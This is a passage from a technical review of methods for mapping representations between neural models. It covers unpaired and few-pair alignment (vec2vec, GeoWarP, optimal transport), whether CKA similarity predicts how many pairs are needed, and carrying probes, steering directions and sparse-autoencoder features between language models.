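The first term makes $C$ agree with the anchors. The second uses no anchors, and it is the reason so few are enough. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ of $\Lambda_Y C - C\Lambda_X$ is $(\lambda^Y_i - \lambda^X_j)\,C_{ij}$, so the penalty grows when $C$ converts a pattern into one with a different eigenvalue. If the graphs have the same shape and no two eigenvalues are equal, each pattern has only one possible match and only its sign is unknown, as with the axes of a cloud whose variances all differ.

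The method then converts $C$ into a matching of individual words, uses that matching to compute a larger and more precise $C$, and repeats these two steps. Finally, it fits an ordinary rotation to the matched pairs. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.01 with two anchors and 0.99 with five, and it did not improve further with more anchors.

Most of the information for this result came from the graphs. Both were built from the same 2,000 words, but the method received only five of the matches. There are $2000!$ ways to match two lists of 2,000 words one to one, so identifying the right one takes about 19,000 bits of information. Five matches supply about 55 bits, or 0.3%. The rest has to come from the shapes of the two graphs, which can provide it only if the two embeddings arrange these words in nearly the same way.

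Five anchors are far too few when the arrangements are less alike. On photographs of birds, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.05 with five anchors, 0.24 with 50 and 0.34 with 250. A rotation fitted directly to the anchors scored 0.00, 0.06 and 0.33, so the graphs helped most with 50 anchors and hardly at all with 250. The method did even worse across languages. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu tested it with 100 English–French word pairs in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026). It translated the words in those pairs correctly, but for "bird", which was not among them, its first choice was *Posté* ("posted").

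Fumero and colleagues also tried replacing the anchors with class labels, which gave the method each image's category but no matches between individual images. With these labels, they connected the first part of one image model to a classifier trained on another, with good accuracy. However, the method needed thousands of these concept labels.

### Translation without pairs

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between text-embedding models without any pairs. These models turn a whole passage into one vector, usually for search. The researchers trained each translator on a million embeddings from one model and a million from another. The two sets were computed from different passages in the same collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, so unlike in the word experiments, there were no hidden matches to recover.

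Their method, *vec2vec*, uses small neural networks to send embeddings from both models into a shared space and back out to either model. Let $F_1$ translate from the first model to the second, and let $F_2$ translate in the opposite direction. Training combines four objectives:

- **Adversarial losses.** Discriminators try to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and to tell which model a vector in the shared space came from. The translators learn to defeat them.
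- **Reconstruction.** An embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency.** Translating there and back should also change nothing, so $F_2(F_1(x)) \approx x$.
- **Preservation of the vector space.** The inner product of two embeddings should be the same before and after translation.

The first three objectives could still allow a translator that swapped two topics, like the swap of stripes and checks in the handbag example. Preserving inner products makes this harder, because each topic must stay as close to every other topic as it was before. In an ablation on one pair of models, the full translator ranked the correct embedding first for 91% of texts. Removing any one of cycle consistency, inner-product preservation or the shared-space discriminators reduced this to zero.

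Jha and colleagues tested all twenty translations among five text models, each time looking for the correct embedding among 8,192 candidates. In six cases, both models were built on BERT, an earlier language model, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. The other fourteen cases are a better test of vec2vec because untranslated embeddings did no better than chance. In these cases, vec2vec ranked the correct embedding first for 82 to 100% of texts.

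They also report the cosine between translated and true embeddings, which is much less informative. In one case the cosine was 0.87 and the correct embedding ranked first 95% of the time. For the same two models, a baseline that matched the two sets of embeddings directly had a cosine of 0.85 but never ranked the correct embedding first. All the embeddings in that target space presumably point in similar directions, so even a wrong answer has a high cosine.

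Accuracy was much lower on material unlike the training data. For medical records, the same fourteen translators ranked the correct embedding first only 1 to 60% of the time. Translation preserved broad concepts better than specific ones. When Jha and colleagues used embeddings to pick one of 19 topics for a tweet, they were right about as often with translated embeddings (24 to 37%) as with the target model's own (24 to 34%). For medical records, the ten most likely of 2,673 disease descriptions included a correct one 9 to 36% of the time with translated embeddings, against 76 to 100% with the target model's own.

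Fitting a map without pairs still takes data from each network. For one translator, Jha and colleagues kept the target side at a million embeddings and varied the number on the source side.

| Unpaired source embeddings | Correct embedding ranked first |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 81% |
| 500,000 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

Anyone who can run both models could get 50,000 pairs for the same effort by giving each passage to both. A method that needs no pairs is therefore useful mainly when one of the models can't be run. Jha and colleagues consider an attacker who steals a database of embeddings but cannot query the model that produced them. The experiment matters to the argument about shared concepts because it shows how much of the map the shape of the data can determine. But the models are all trained to place similar texts close together, so translating their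 outputs is probably easier than translating activations from the middle of a language model.

Training is also slow and unstable. Each translator took one to seven days on a graphics processor, and Jha and colleagues trained from several random starts and kept the best result. Anyone who repeats this needs a way to identify the best run, and checking runs against known matches would require pairs.

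A later method, mini-vec2vec, replaces the adversarial training with three simpler steps. It matches clusters across the two spaces, fits a linear map to the matches and refines the result. This reuses the fit-and-match loop from word translation, with clusters in place of the seed dictionary. The method still needs enough unpaired embeddings in each space to locate the clusters.

### Rotating one cloud onto another

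Narayanaswamy and colleagues also avoid adversarial training. Their method scales all activations to unit length, so that they lie on a sphere, and searches for the rotation or reflection $R$ that best fits one cloud over the other. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $Rx_i$ and $y_j$, the quantity to maximise is

$$J_\sigma(R) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\theta_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

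where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of points in the two clouds. The search starts with a large $\sigma$, which makes even distant points count, and gradually reduces it. The fit thus proceeds from the overall shape to clusters and then to individual points.

For each of three sets of images, one experiment trained two identical networks, then connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a map $R$. The search for $R$ used 1,024 images and no pairs, with 50 random starts. For comparison, a rotation was fitted with all 1,024 images as pairs.

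| Images | Accuracy with no pairs | Accuracy with 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 31.2% | 34.5% |

The result for ten classes implies that the classes were not equally spaced. If they had been, all matchings would have fit equally well, and no method could have found the right one without pairs. The setting is very favourable, though, because the networks share an architecture, a task and training data.

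The search often gets stuck on a bad fit, and small changes in its settings can have large effects. At $\sigma \approx 0.2$, high values of $J_\sigma$ went with high accuracy, so one can use $J_\sigma$ to choose among the random starts without any pairs. For word embeddings and for CLIP, Narayanaswamy and colleagues say that anchors are often still necessary. With 100 English–French pairs, their method ranked *cheval* second for "horse" and *oiseau* seventh for "bird". This was better than the result from latent functional maps on the same pairs, but still not a reliable translation.

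### Image and text encoders

Pairs take the most work to make when someone has to describe each image, and models also agree least on fine detail when one handles images and the other handles text. In *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the Structure Guide You*, Gröger, Wen and colleagues (2025) used 80,000 captioned photographs, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million. They left an image model and a language model unchanged and trained a small map from each into a shared space, so that an image landed near its own caption and far from other captions.

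With limited pairs, such maps can fit the training examples while scrambling everything else. To prevent this, the method adds a penalty called STRUCTURE. Let $X$ hold one model's normalised and centred activations, and $A$ the same inputs in the shared space. A softmax turns each row of similarities into probabilities,

$$P_X = \operatorname{softmax}(XX^\top/\tau), \qquad P_A = \operatorname{softmax}(AA^\top/\tau),$$

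where $\tau$ controls how strongly the nearest inputs dominate. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $P_X$ and $P_A$, a measure of how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It is small when each input keeps its neighbours. Because it compares a model only with its own mapped activations, it doesn't depend on the pairing.

The test was to find the right caption for a photograph in Flickr30k, a separate collection. A linear map from the last layers ranked the right caption first for 32.5% of photographs. Choosing layers that were more similar raised this to 35.3%, and adding the penalty raised it to 65.8%. The full method was again better at classifying photographs into broad categories. It was right for 96% of photographs in ten everyday classes but only 13% in a collection of pets. Gröger and colleagues found that a few labelled examples per class from the target collection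 could largely close the gap to models trained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

Two methods from 2026 work with 500 pairs or fewer, but also use a large pool of unpaired images and captions. SOTAlign, by Roschmann and colleagues, first fits a linear alignment to the pairs. It then trains a second pair of maps to stay consistent with that alignment on the unpaired data.

Kordes and Dorent use the pairs as anchors instead. Their method computes the profile of every unpaired image and caption, then matches the two sets by *optimal transport*. If $c_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity between the profiles of image $i$ and caption $j$, it chooses weights $\pi_{ij}$ that minimise

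$$\sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij} c_{ij} - \varepsilon H(\pi),$$

where the entropy $H$ spreads each match over several candidates when the choice is unclear. Every image must have the same total weight, and so must every caption. This prevents a few captions from becoming the match for a large share of the images, a common problem when each image simply takes its nearest caption. Finally, the method trains a small map for each model to reproduce these matches, so new inputs don't need the anchors.

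Kordes and Dorent ran both methods with 500 pairs, along with a baseline that used only the pairs. They also tried matching molecules to written descriptions. The table shows how often the correct text ranked first among 400, where guessing would give 0.25%.

| Method | Flickr30k | MS-COCO | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 22.1% | 14.6% | 16.1% |
| SOTAlign | 35.6% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| Distilled optimal transport | 36.6% | 29.1% | 22.1% |

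The two methods are about equally accurate on photographs, and both are much more accurate than the baseline. These figures aren't comparable with the 65.8% for STRUCTURE, which came from larger models and a different test.

The images and captions in the unpaired pool came from different photographs, so there were no hidden matches. When Kordes and Dorent added hidden matches, until every image had its caption in the pool, the results hardly changed. This suggests that the method relies on the overall shape of the two clouds and would work on data collected separately.

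With no pairs, however, the established methods tested on these models performed close to chance. This doesn't contradict the results of Schnaus and colleagues, whose alignment without pairs was far better than guessing but still ranked many wrong captions ahead of the right one.

Unpaired data could replace some of the pairs, but not all. With 500 pairs, increasing the number of unpaired inputs from 100 to 30,000 raised the share of correct captions ranked in the top ten from about 63% to 80%. The baseline reached about 90% with 8,000 pairs, and from that point distilled optimal transport had little advantage over it.

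## Whether similarity predicts the number of examples needed

Five anchor pairs were enough to match 2,000 words across two English embeddings, while mappings between image and text models kept improving with thousands of captioned photographs. Perhaps the English embeddings needed fewer pairs because they are more alike. But the experiments also differed in method, data and target accuracy, so testing this explanation requires comparing many pairs of models under the same conditions. Schnaus and colleagues came closest in October 2026, when they ran one method, GeoWarP, on dozens of model pairs and compared the results with CKA, a measure of similarity.

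### How GeoWarP finds a map

GeoWarP looks for the rotation or reflection that takes one model's activations to the other's. It matches groups of inputs before individual ones, because image and text models agree mostly on broad categories. For images and captions, the procedure is:

1. Take 10,000 random activations from each model and divide each sample into 30 clusters.
2. Search the $30!$ ways of matching the two sets of clusters (about $10^{32}$) for the one with the highest CKA between the cluster centres.
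3. Do this 30 times on fresh samples. If $A_s$ and $B_s$ hold the cluster centres from round $s$ and $P_s$ is the matching, average the results into $M = \frac{1}{900}\sum_s A_s^\top P_s B_s$.
4. Score image $i$ against caption $j$ by $x_i^\top M y_j$, which is high when their clusters tend to match. Choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total score and fit a rotation to it.
5. Match a fresh batch of mapped images to captions, refit the rotation, and repeat 100 times.

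Known pairs are optional. GeoWarP adds any that are available as extra points with a fixed match, both when it matches the clusters and when it fits the rotation.

For the image model DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B, FOSCTTM fell from 0.148 after one round of clustering to 0.076 after 30 rounds and 0.020 after the final step. Results depend heavily on the quality of the search in step 2. On text encoders, FOSCTTM before refinement was 0.070 with the search from mini-vec2vec and 0.000 with GeoWarP's.

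Without pairs, mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223 over 21 combinations of an image model and a language model, compared with 0.154 for GeoWarP on the same combinations. When Schnaus and colleagues took the captions from a different collection of photographs, GeoWarP's average rose to 0.236, still far better than chance.

### Similarity and accuracy without pairs

The 21 combinations on four sets of captions give 84 results. Across them, CKA explained 73% of the variance in FOSCTTM and the neighbour score explained 40%. Schnaus and colleagues then tested fourteen kinds of paired data, mostly from the natural sciences, and found that CKA explained 69% of the variance, with a rank correlation of −0.82. These are eight of the fourteen:

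| What the two models represent | CKA | FOSCTTM, no pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression and surface proteins in the same cells | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Gene expression and DNA accessibility in blood cells | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Atomic structures, in two models of interatomic forces | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Text passages, in two text encoders | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Brain scans of two people | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Tissue images and gene expression | 0.62 | 0.37 |
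| Gene expression in humans and in mice | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Images and spectra of galaxies | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Much of the correlation comes from the cases where alignment failed completely. Six of the fourteen cases had a CKA of at most 0.25, and all six scored close to chance. For the other eight, the published values give an $R^2$ of only about 0.15 and a rank correlation of about −0.25. Eight cases are too few to rule out a stronger trend, but of the two with a CKA of 0.62, one aligned almost perfectly and the other barely aligned. A very low CKA is therefore a good predictor that alignment without pairs will fail, but a higher one doesn't predict how well it will work.

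Symmetry may explain some of the exceptions. In one dataset of cells from four cell lines, CKA was 0.86 but FOSCTTM was 0.21. In the run that Schnaus and colleagues illustrate, GeoWarP separated the four lines correctly but swapped two of them. This is the same ambiguity as in the triangle with two equal sides, and one known pair from either swapped line might be enough to correct it. Results for gene expression and surface proteins, the case with the highest CKA, varied widely between random seeds, possibly for the same reason.

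GeoWarP matches clusters by maximising CKA, which is one reason it would do well when CKA is high. The performance of a method with a different objective might depend more on another similarity score.

The similarity between two models also depends on the inputs used to compare them. Schnaus and colleagues represented each caption by prompting Qwen3-8B to imagine the scene and averaging its activations over the text it generated. On short captions, these representations aligned better with DINOv2's than those from either of the other two language models. On long, detailed captions, they aligned worse than the other two with every image model.

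Even if CKA perfectly predicted the number of pairs needed, it would be of limited use to someone who has none, because computing it requires pairs. A hundred pairs might be enough to recognise when a mapping won't work, but GeoWarP could use the same hundred to improve the map. Step 2 of GeoWarP produces a CKA value without pairs, but this is the highest value its search could find among $10^{32}$ matchings, so even unrelated models would appear somewhat similar.

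### What a few pairs add

The results so far measure accuracy with no pairs, which is one point on each learning curve. We need the rest of each curve to know how many pairs similar models require.

Schnaus and colleagues tested the full range of pair counts only on DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B. With up to 20 pairs, the best competing method's FOSCTTM was 14 to 28 times GeoWarP's. That ratio fell to 5.4 at 50 pairs and 3.2 at 100. With 1,000 pairs, a rotation fitted to the pairs alone did nearly as well as GeoWarP.

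Most competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP with none, but this range probably overstates how many paired examples unpaired data can replace for two typical models. It comes from DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, which had a FOSCTTM of about 0.02 with no paired examples, compared with an average of 0.154 for all 21 combinations of models. They also put 80% of small photographs into the right one of ten classes, compared with an average of 47%. Matching a FOSCTTM of 0.154 should take far fewer paired examples. Because the range comes from only one combination, it cannot show how the required number changes with similarity.

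An experiment in the appendix allows a small comparison. Schnaus and colleagues trained an image generator without any text, then used maps from two text encoders, MPNet and Contriever, to generate pictures from captions. They scored each picture by the share of questions about its caption that another model answered correctly from the picture.

| Known pairs | GeoWarP, MPNet | GeoWarP, Contriever | Linear map, MPNet | Linear map, Contriever |
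|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

MPNet needed one pair to reach 0.62 with GeoWarP, and Contriever needed somewhere between two and ten. With a linear map fitted only to the pairs, the two encoders did about equally well at every number of pairs. So the choice of encoder mattered most when the method relied on the shape of the unpaired data, and ten pairs removed most of that difference. We would expect this if similarity mainly reduces the need for the first few pairs. But the comparison covers only two encoders, Schnaus and colleagues give no CKA for Contriever, and MPNet's training data included captions from the same collection.

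### Earlier evidence from word translation

Research on word translation had already linked similarity to how well mapping works without example pairs. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues on new languages. In place of a dictionary, they also tried treating words spelled the same in both languages as translations. To measure dissimilarity, they built a graph for each language by linking words to their nearest neighbours, then compared the eigenvalues of the two graphs.

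| Languages | Dissimilarity | Accuracy, no pairs | Accuracy, identical spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 82% | 83% |
| English–Polish | 2.56 | 47% | 53% |
| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 33% | 39% |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45% | 47% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 30% | 24% |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0% | 43% |
| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0% | 31% |
| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0% | 28% |

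Dissimilarity had a correlation of 0.89 (ignoring the sign) with accuracy when no pairs were used. When identically spelled words served as the dictionary, the correlation was weaker, at about 0.69 when calculated from the table. This again suggests that similarity matters less once some pairs are available, although the data cover only eight language pairs. Like CKA, the dissimilarity score could not be computed without pairs, because it used known translations.

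The search caused some of the failures. In about one run in ten, the method did roughly as well on Greek, Estonian and Finnish as on Turkish. The embeddings were the same in every run, so they contained enough information for a useful map, which the other runs failed to find. Accuracy also fell to almost zero, even for English and Spanish, when the two embeddings were trained on different kinds of text or with different algorithms.

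The number of pairs needed can also depend on the search method. *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (2018) describes a method that failed on English and Finnish with 25 known translations. With an added constraint based on word frequency, it found a good solution from the same 25.

Marchisio, Saad-Eldin and colleagues (2022), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Graph Matching via Optimal Transport*, come closer to measuring the required number itself. They translated words for 40 language pairs with dictionaries of different sizes. One method fitted a rotation to the dictionary. Another, GOAT, also searched for the matching of all the words that best preserved the similarities within each language. For four of the languages, this is the smallest dictionary, out of 25, 200, 1,000 and 2,000 words, that gave at least 45% accuracy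 when translating from English:

| Translating into | Fitted rotation | GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 1,000 | 25 |
| Bosnian | 2,000 | 25 |
| Persian | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Bengali | more than 2,000 | 2,000 |

The required number clearly varies between languages, and the choice of method can change it by a factor of up to 80. Estonian needed only 25 pairs here, although it had failed completely without pairs in the earlier study. These numbers depend on the accuracy target. Persian reached 43% with 25 words, so it would count as easy if the target were 40%. The dictionaries also used the most frequent words first and left the rest for testing, so the test words changed with dictionary size.

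Marchisio and colleagues also scored how similar the embeddings were, so a study like theirs could test whether similarity predicts the number of examples needed. But any correlation might reflect the quality of the embeddings. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020) reports that embeddings in different languages become similar only with enough training. Spanish embeddings trained on little text were as hard to align with English as embeddings of Quechua, an indigenous language of the Andes.

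Similarity scores that need no pairs have the same problem. Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret is in the Spectra*, compared the singular values of two embeddings, which can be computed separately:

$$\text{SVG} = \sum_i \big(\log \sigma_i^{(1)} - \log \sigma_i^{(2)}\big)^2 .$$

Over hundreds of language pairs, their scores predicted translation accuracy better than earlier scores, whose reported correlations were based on only eight or ten pairs. But two unrelated clouds of points can have identical singular values, so an SVG of zero does not guarantee that a good map exists. Another of their successful scores averages how sensitive each embedding is to small errors. It does not measure similarity, since two stable embeddings with nothing in common could score as well as two similar ones. Its success suggests that some of the apparent effect of similarity comes from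 both embeddings being well trained.

Deliberately changing similarity gives better evidence of its effect than a correlation does. *IsoVec* (Marchisio, Verma and colleagues, 2022) added a measure of similarity to the training objective for word embeddings. The embeddings became more similar and translation improved, even when the two languages' texts came from different domains. This is evidence that greater similarity improves accuracy, but it doesn't measure how similarity affects the number of pairs needed.

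### Similarity to people and learning from labels

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, derived a formula that connects similarity to the number of examples, but for labels rather than pairs. A teacher and a student both know the same $n$ objects. The teacher describes a new one by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cat or to the car?" Because the two represent objects differently, each answer is wrong for the student with probability $\epsilon$. Each answer therefore carries at most

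$$C(\epsilon) = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of information, and placing the new object in a $d$-dimensional space takes at least on the order of $d \log n / C(\epsilon)$ answers.

An answer carries up to 0.53 bits at 90% agreement but only 0.19 at 75%, so the lower bound on the number of labels needed is 2.8 times higher at 75%. At 50%, the answers carry no information. Below 50% they become useful again, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them. The number of labels needed should therefore be highest at medium agreement, and performance with a fixed number of labels should be U-shaped as agreement increases.

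Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with over 425,000 human similarity judgments. Given a few labelled examples per class, the most human-like models classified new photographs most accurately, and the least human-like did better than those in the middle. With one example per class, this U-shaped relation explained about 20% of the variance in accuracy.

The match with the theory is weaker than it looks. The formula predicts the worst performance at 50% agreement, but the analysis measured how far each model was from the average model. Unless the least human-like models disagreed with people more than half the time, the theory predicts that they would do worst. Their success probably has another cause, such as training that produced good features with an unusual arrangement. BEiT models, for example, had very low similarity to people but learned well from few labels. The theory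 also assumes a set of objects that the teacher and student both know, which are already paired inputs, so it cannot predict how many pairs two models need.

### A decisive experiment

A better test would measure the required number directly for many pairs of models. Similarity could affect this number by limiting how good the map can ever become, or by changing how fast it improves. Suppose that the error falls towards a floor $e_\infty$ as pairs are added:

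$$\text{err}(n) \approx e_\infty + \frac{a}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n(e) \approx \frac{a}{e - e_\infty}.$$

For a least-squares map, $a$ grows with the noise and the effective dimension. With a target error of 0.4, a floor of 0.1 and $a = 12$, the map needs 40 pairs. If the models share less and the floor rises to 0.3, it needs 120. If the floor stays at 0.1 but the effective dimension quadruples, and $a$ with it, the map needs 160. More similar models can therefore need more pairs, and $n(e)$ alone does not show whether the floor or $a$ is the cause.

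The experiment should therefore fit the whole curve, using the same test inputs for every number of examples. *An Analysis of Euclidean vs. Graph-Based Framing for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (2021) varied the number of known translations from 100 to 4,000 for two language pairs. Adapting that design would require perhaps a hundred pairs of models, smaller numbers of examples, and several random draws for each number. The experiment should compare a method that uses only paired examples with one that also uses a fixed pool of unpaired inputs, and measure similarity on paired examples that neither method sees.

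A test of whether similarity predicts the number of examples needed should separately control for effective dimension. Schnaus and colleagues found that, for DINOv2 and two language models, ten principal components accounted for most of the measured CKA. In such a case, a few pairs might be enough for a rough map simply because few directions matter. One check is to stretch the source model's activations along some directions. This changes CKA, but once there are more pairs than directions, an ordinary least-squares map makes exactly the same predictions as before. Any change in $n(e)$ must then come from the mapping method's assumptions about shape.

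An experimenter could measure a model's symmetry by shuffling its cluster centres and searching for the shuffle with the highest CKA to the original order. A high score means that some groups could swap places with little change to the model's pattern of similarities, like the two cell lines that GeoWarP swapped. This measurement requires no pairs, and the score should predict how many pairs are needed to remove the remaining ambiguity.

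Testing the effect of shared training data would require training small models from scratch, some on the same text, some on separate halves of it and some on different sources. Each model should be trained on the same amount of text, because poorly trained Spanish embeddings were hard to align. An additional objective like the one in *IsoVec* could then make some models more similar without changing their data. If these models needed fewer pairs at the same effective dimension and level of symmetry, similarity itself would explain the reduction. If they needed just as many, the correlation with CKA would mostly reflect how the models were trained and how the data are arranged.

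## Carrying steering directions and learned features between models

Most experiments so far scored a map by where it put activations, such as whether an image landed near its own caption. Steering is a harder test because the target model has to respond to a translated direction much as it would to one of its own. Maps between language models usually partly pass this test, but researchers have mostly fitted them on hundreds or thousands of words or texts rather than a handful.

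### One rule for reading, another for steering

An affine map $h_B \approx M h_A + b$ turns a steering direction $\delta$ in model A into $M\delta$ in model B. A probe $w$ from A can score B's activations only after the reverse map $M'$ translates them into A's activation space, so in B the probe becomes $M'^\top w$.

The two rules can give quite different vectors. Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A, but with the first one tripled. The vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(3, 1)$ when carried over as a steering direction, but $(\tfrac13, 1)$ when carried over as a probe, because the probe has to undo the tripling before adding the two numbers. The cosine between the results is 0.6. If B's activations are a rotation of A's, however, the reverse map is $M^\top$, and both rules give $Mw$.

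Sadeghi and Becker tried each rule on the wrong kind of vector. Probes carried into Gemma with the steering rule kept at most 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, compared with 86 to 91% with the probe rule. Mean differences carried out of Gemma with the probe rule had almost no effect on the other models, or a slightly negative one. With the steering rule, they had 62 to 81% of the effect of the target model's own mean differences.

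Steering also needs a more accurate map than probing does. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. With such a map, carrying a probe is equivalent to scoring the fitting texts with A's probe and then fitting a linear readout in B to predict the scores, so only one number per text has to be accurate. A carried steering direction has a value for every coordinate of B, and the later layers may respond to any of them. An error that wouldn't affect a probe can therefore weaken the steering effect or change some other behaviour.

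### Stitching models from one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, mapped activations between smaller and larger models of the same family, which had learned from the same text. They trained an upward map $T_\uparrow$ and a downward map $T_\downarrow$ together, both affine, to minimise

$$\lVert T_\uparrow h_A - h_B \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow h_B - h_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\downarrow T_\uparrow h_A - h_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\uparrow T_\downarrow h_B - h_B \rVert^2 .$$

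The last two terms push the maps toward undoing each other. The researchers tested the maps by *stitching* the models together. One model ran its early layers, a map translated the activation, and the other model finished the computation. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller starts, larger finishes | Larger starts, smaller finishes |
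|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every stitched model did worse than both of the models it combined, though the one that passed GPT-2 small's activations to the larger model did only slightly worse than GPT-2 small. Mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. The map into the larger model therefore preserved nearly all the information the smaller model used, but the larger model performed worse with the mapped activations than with its own.

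Chen and colleagues also carried whole collections of learned features, in the form of sparse autoencoders. For an activation $h$, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$f = \sigma(E h + c), \qquad \hat h = D f + d,$$

where $f$ has one entry per feature and is much longer than $h$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each activation from a few active features. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible under that restriction. Each feature has two vectors. Row $i$ of $E$ detects feature $i$, like a probe, and column $i$ of $D$ is what the feature adds to the activation, like a steering direction.

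To use the smaller model's autoencoder in the larger model, one can map the activation down, run the autoencoder, and map the result back up. If $M_\downarrow$ and $M_\uparrow$ are the matrices of the two maps, this is the same as a new autoencoder with

$$E' = E M_\downarrow, \qquad D' = M_\uparrow D,$$

and adjusted offsets. The detectors follow the probe rule and the added directions follow the steering rule.

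The carried autoencoder left up to 42% of the variance in the larger Gemma model unexplained, partly because it can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. It was more useful as a starting point for training. In Pythia, training the carried autoencoder further until it explained about 90% of the variance took 30 to 50% less computation than training a new one to that level, including the computation used to fit the maps.

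Some features transferred much better than others. To distinguish structural features from content features, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. A feature for the last comma in a list would be active in every version, while a feature for food would be active in only some. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while content features tended to transfer either well or badly.

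Steering showed a similar split. For each of several European languages, Chen and colleagues used 100 English sentences and their translations to find a direction from English towards that language. They then carried the directions between the two Gemma models and used them to try to make the target model answer English prompts in the other language. Some carried directions worked about as well as the target model's own and others hardly worked at all, with few in between. Directions for more common languages tended to work better.

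This pattern would be expected if abstractions are useful but not unique. It could also reflect a lack of data, since rare languages are presumably also rare in the general internet text that Chen and colleagues used to fit the maps. Both models might represent a language in compatible ways, but the map might have been fitted on too little text in that language to match those representations. Refitting the map with more text in those languages would help distinguish these explanations. If steering then worked, the original map had too few relevant examples.

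The 100 translations per language served as concept labels, since the method used them to find the direction in the source model. The method also used text in the chosen language to set how strongly to steer the target model, so the transfer involved labels on that side too.

### The Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed a reason why such maps should exist. Their hypothesis is that if two language models share a tokenizer and training data, some affine map approximately converts the activations at a layer of one into those at a layer of the other. They suppose that there is a universal space of features, and that each model keeps a linear projection of it. If $u$ is an input's position in the universal space, then

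$$h_A = P_A^\top u + b_A, \qquad h_B = P_B^\top u + b_B .$$

The proposed map uses a pseudo-inverse to send $h_A$ back to the universal space, then applies $P_B^\top$. A pseudo-inverse is the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that loses information.

The assumptions don't guarantee that this map works. Suppose the universal space has three independent coordinates, and model A keeps the first and second while model B keeps the first and third. No map can recover the third coordinate from A. An exact map requires A to keep everything that B keeps, which a small model generally can't do for a larger one. For steering, only the concept's own direction has to lie in the part that A keeps. A small model could therefore supply good steering directions for a larger one even when its activations don't predict the larger model's activations well.

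Bello and colleagues applied steering directions from smaller models to larger ones in the same family and concluded that affine maps can preserve their effect. In one example, a direction for dogs mapped from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one made the larger model continue an unrelated sentence with a dog-catcher and fleas. They also compared sparse autoencoders from the two models and found that a linear map could reconstruct one set of feature directions from the other better than it could for random matrices. This is weaker evidence because random matrices are a weak baseline and the comparison matches features by their position in each list, even though separately trained autoencoders may not list corresponding features in the same order.

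Other groups, including Lee and colleagues and Oozeer and colleagues, also used linear maps to move steering vectors between models of different sizes in 2025, as Chen and colleagues mention. Such studies can show whether a map good enough for probing is also good enough for steering only if they test both on the same models. Chen and colleagues moved probes between Pythia models, where the transferred probes worked nearly as well as the larger model's own, but tested steering between Gemma models.

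### Probing and steering through the same maps

Sadeghi and Becker made this comparison with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built each map from 12,800 neutral texts, using each of 6,400 Wikipedia sentences once in full and once cut in half, so they had fewer than 12,800 independent examples.

For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how strongly a model preferred the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was". A harder push has a larger effect but also disrupts more of the model's other behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at whatever strength caused the same average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. If $S_B$ is the effect in the target at that strength, and $\Delta\mu$ is a model's mean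 difference, the share that survives the transfer is

$$\rho_{\text{steer}} = \frac{S_B(M\,\Delta\mu_A)}{S_B(\Delta\mu_B)} .$$

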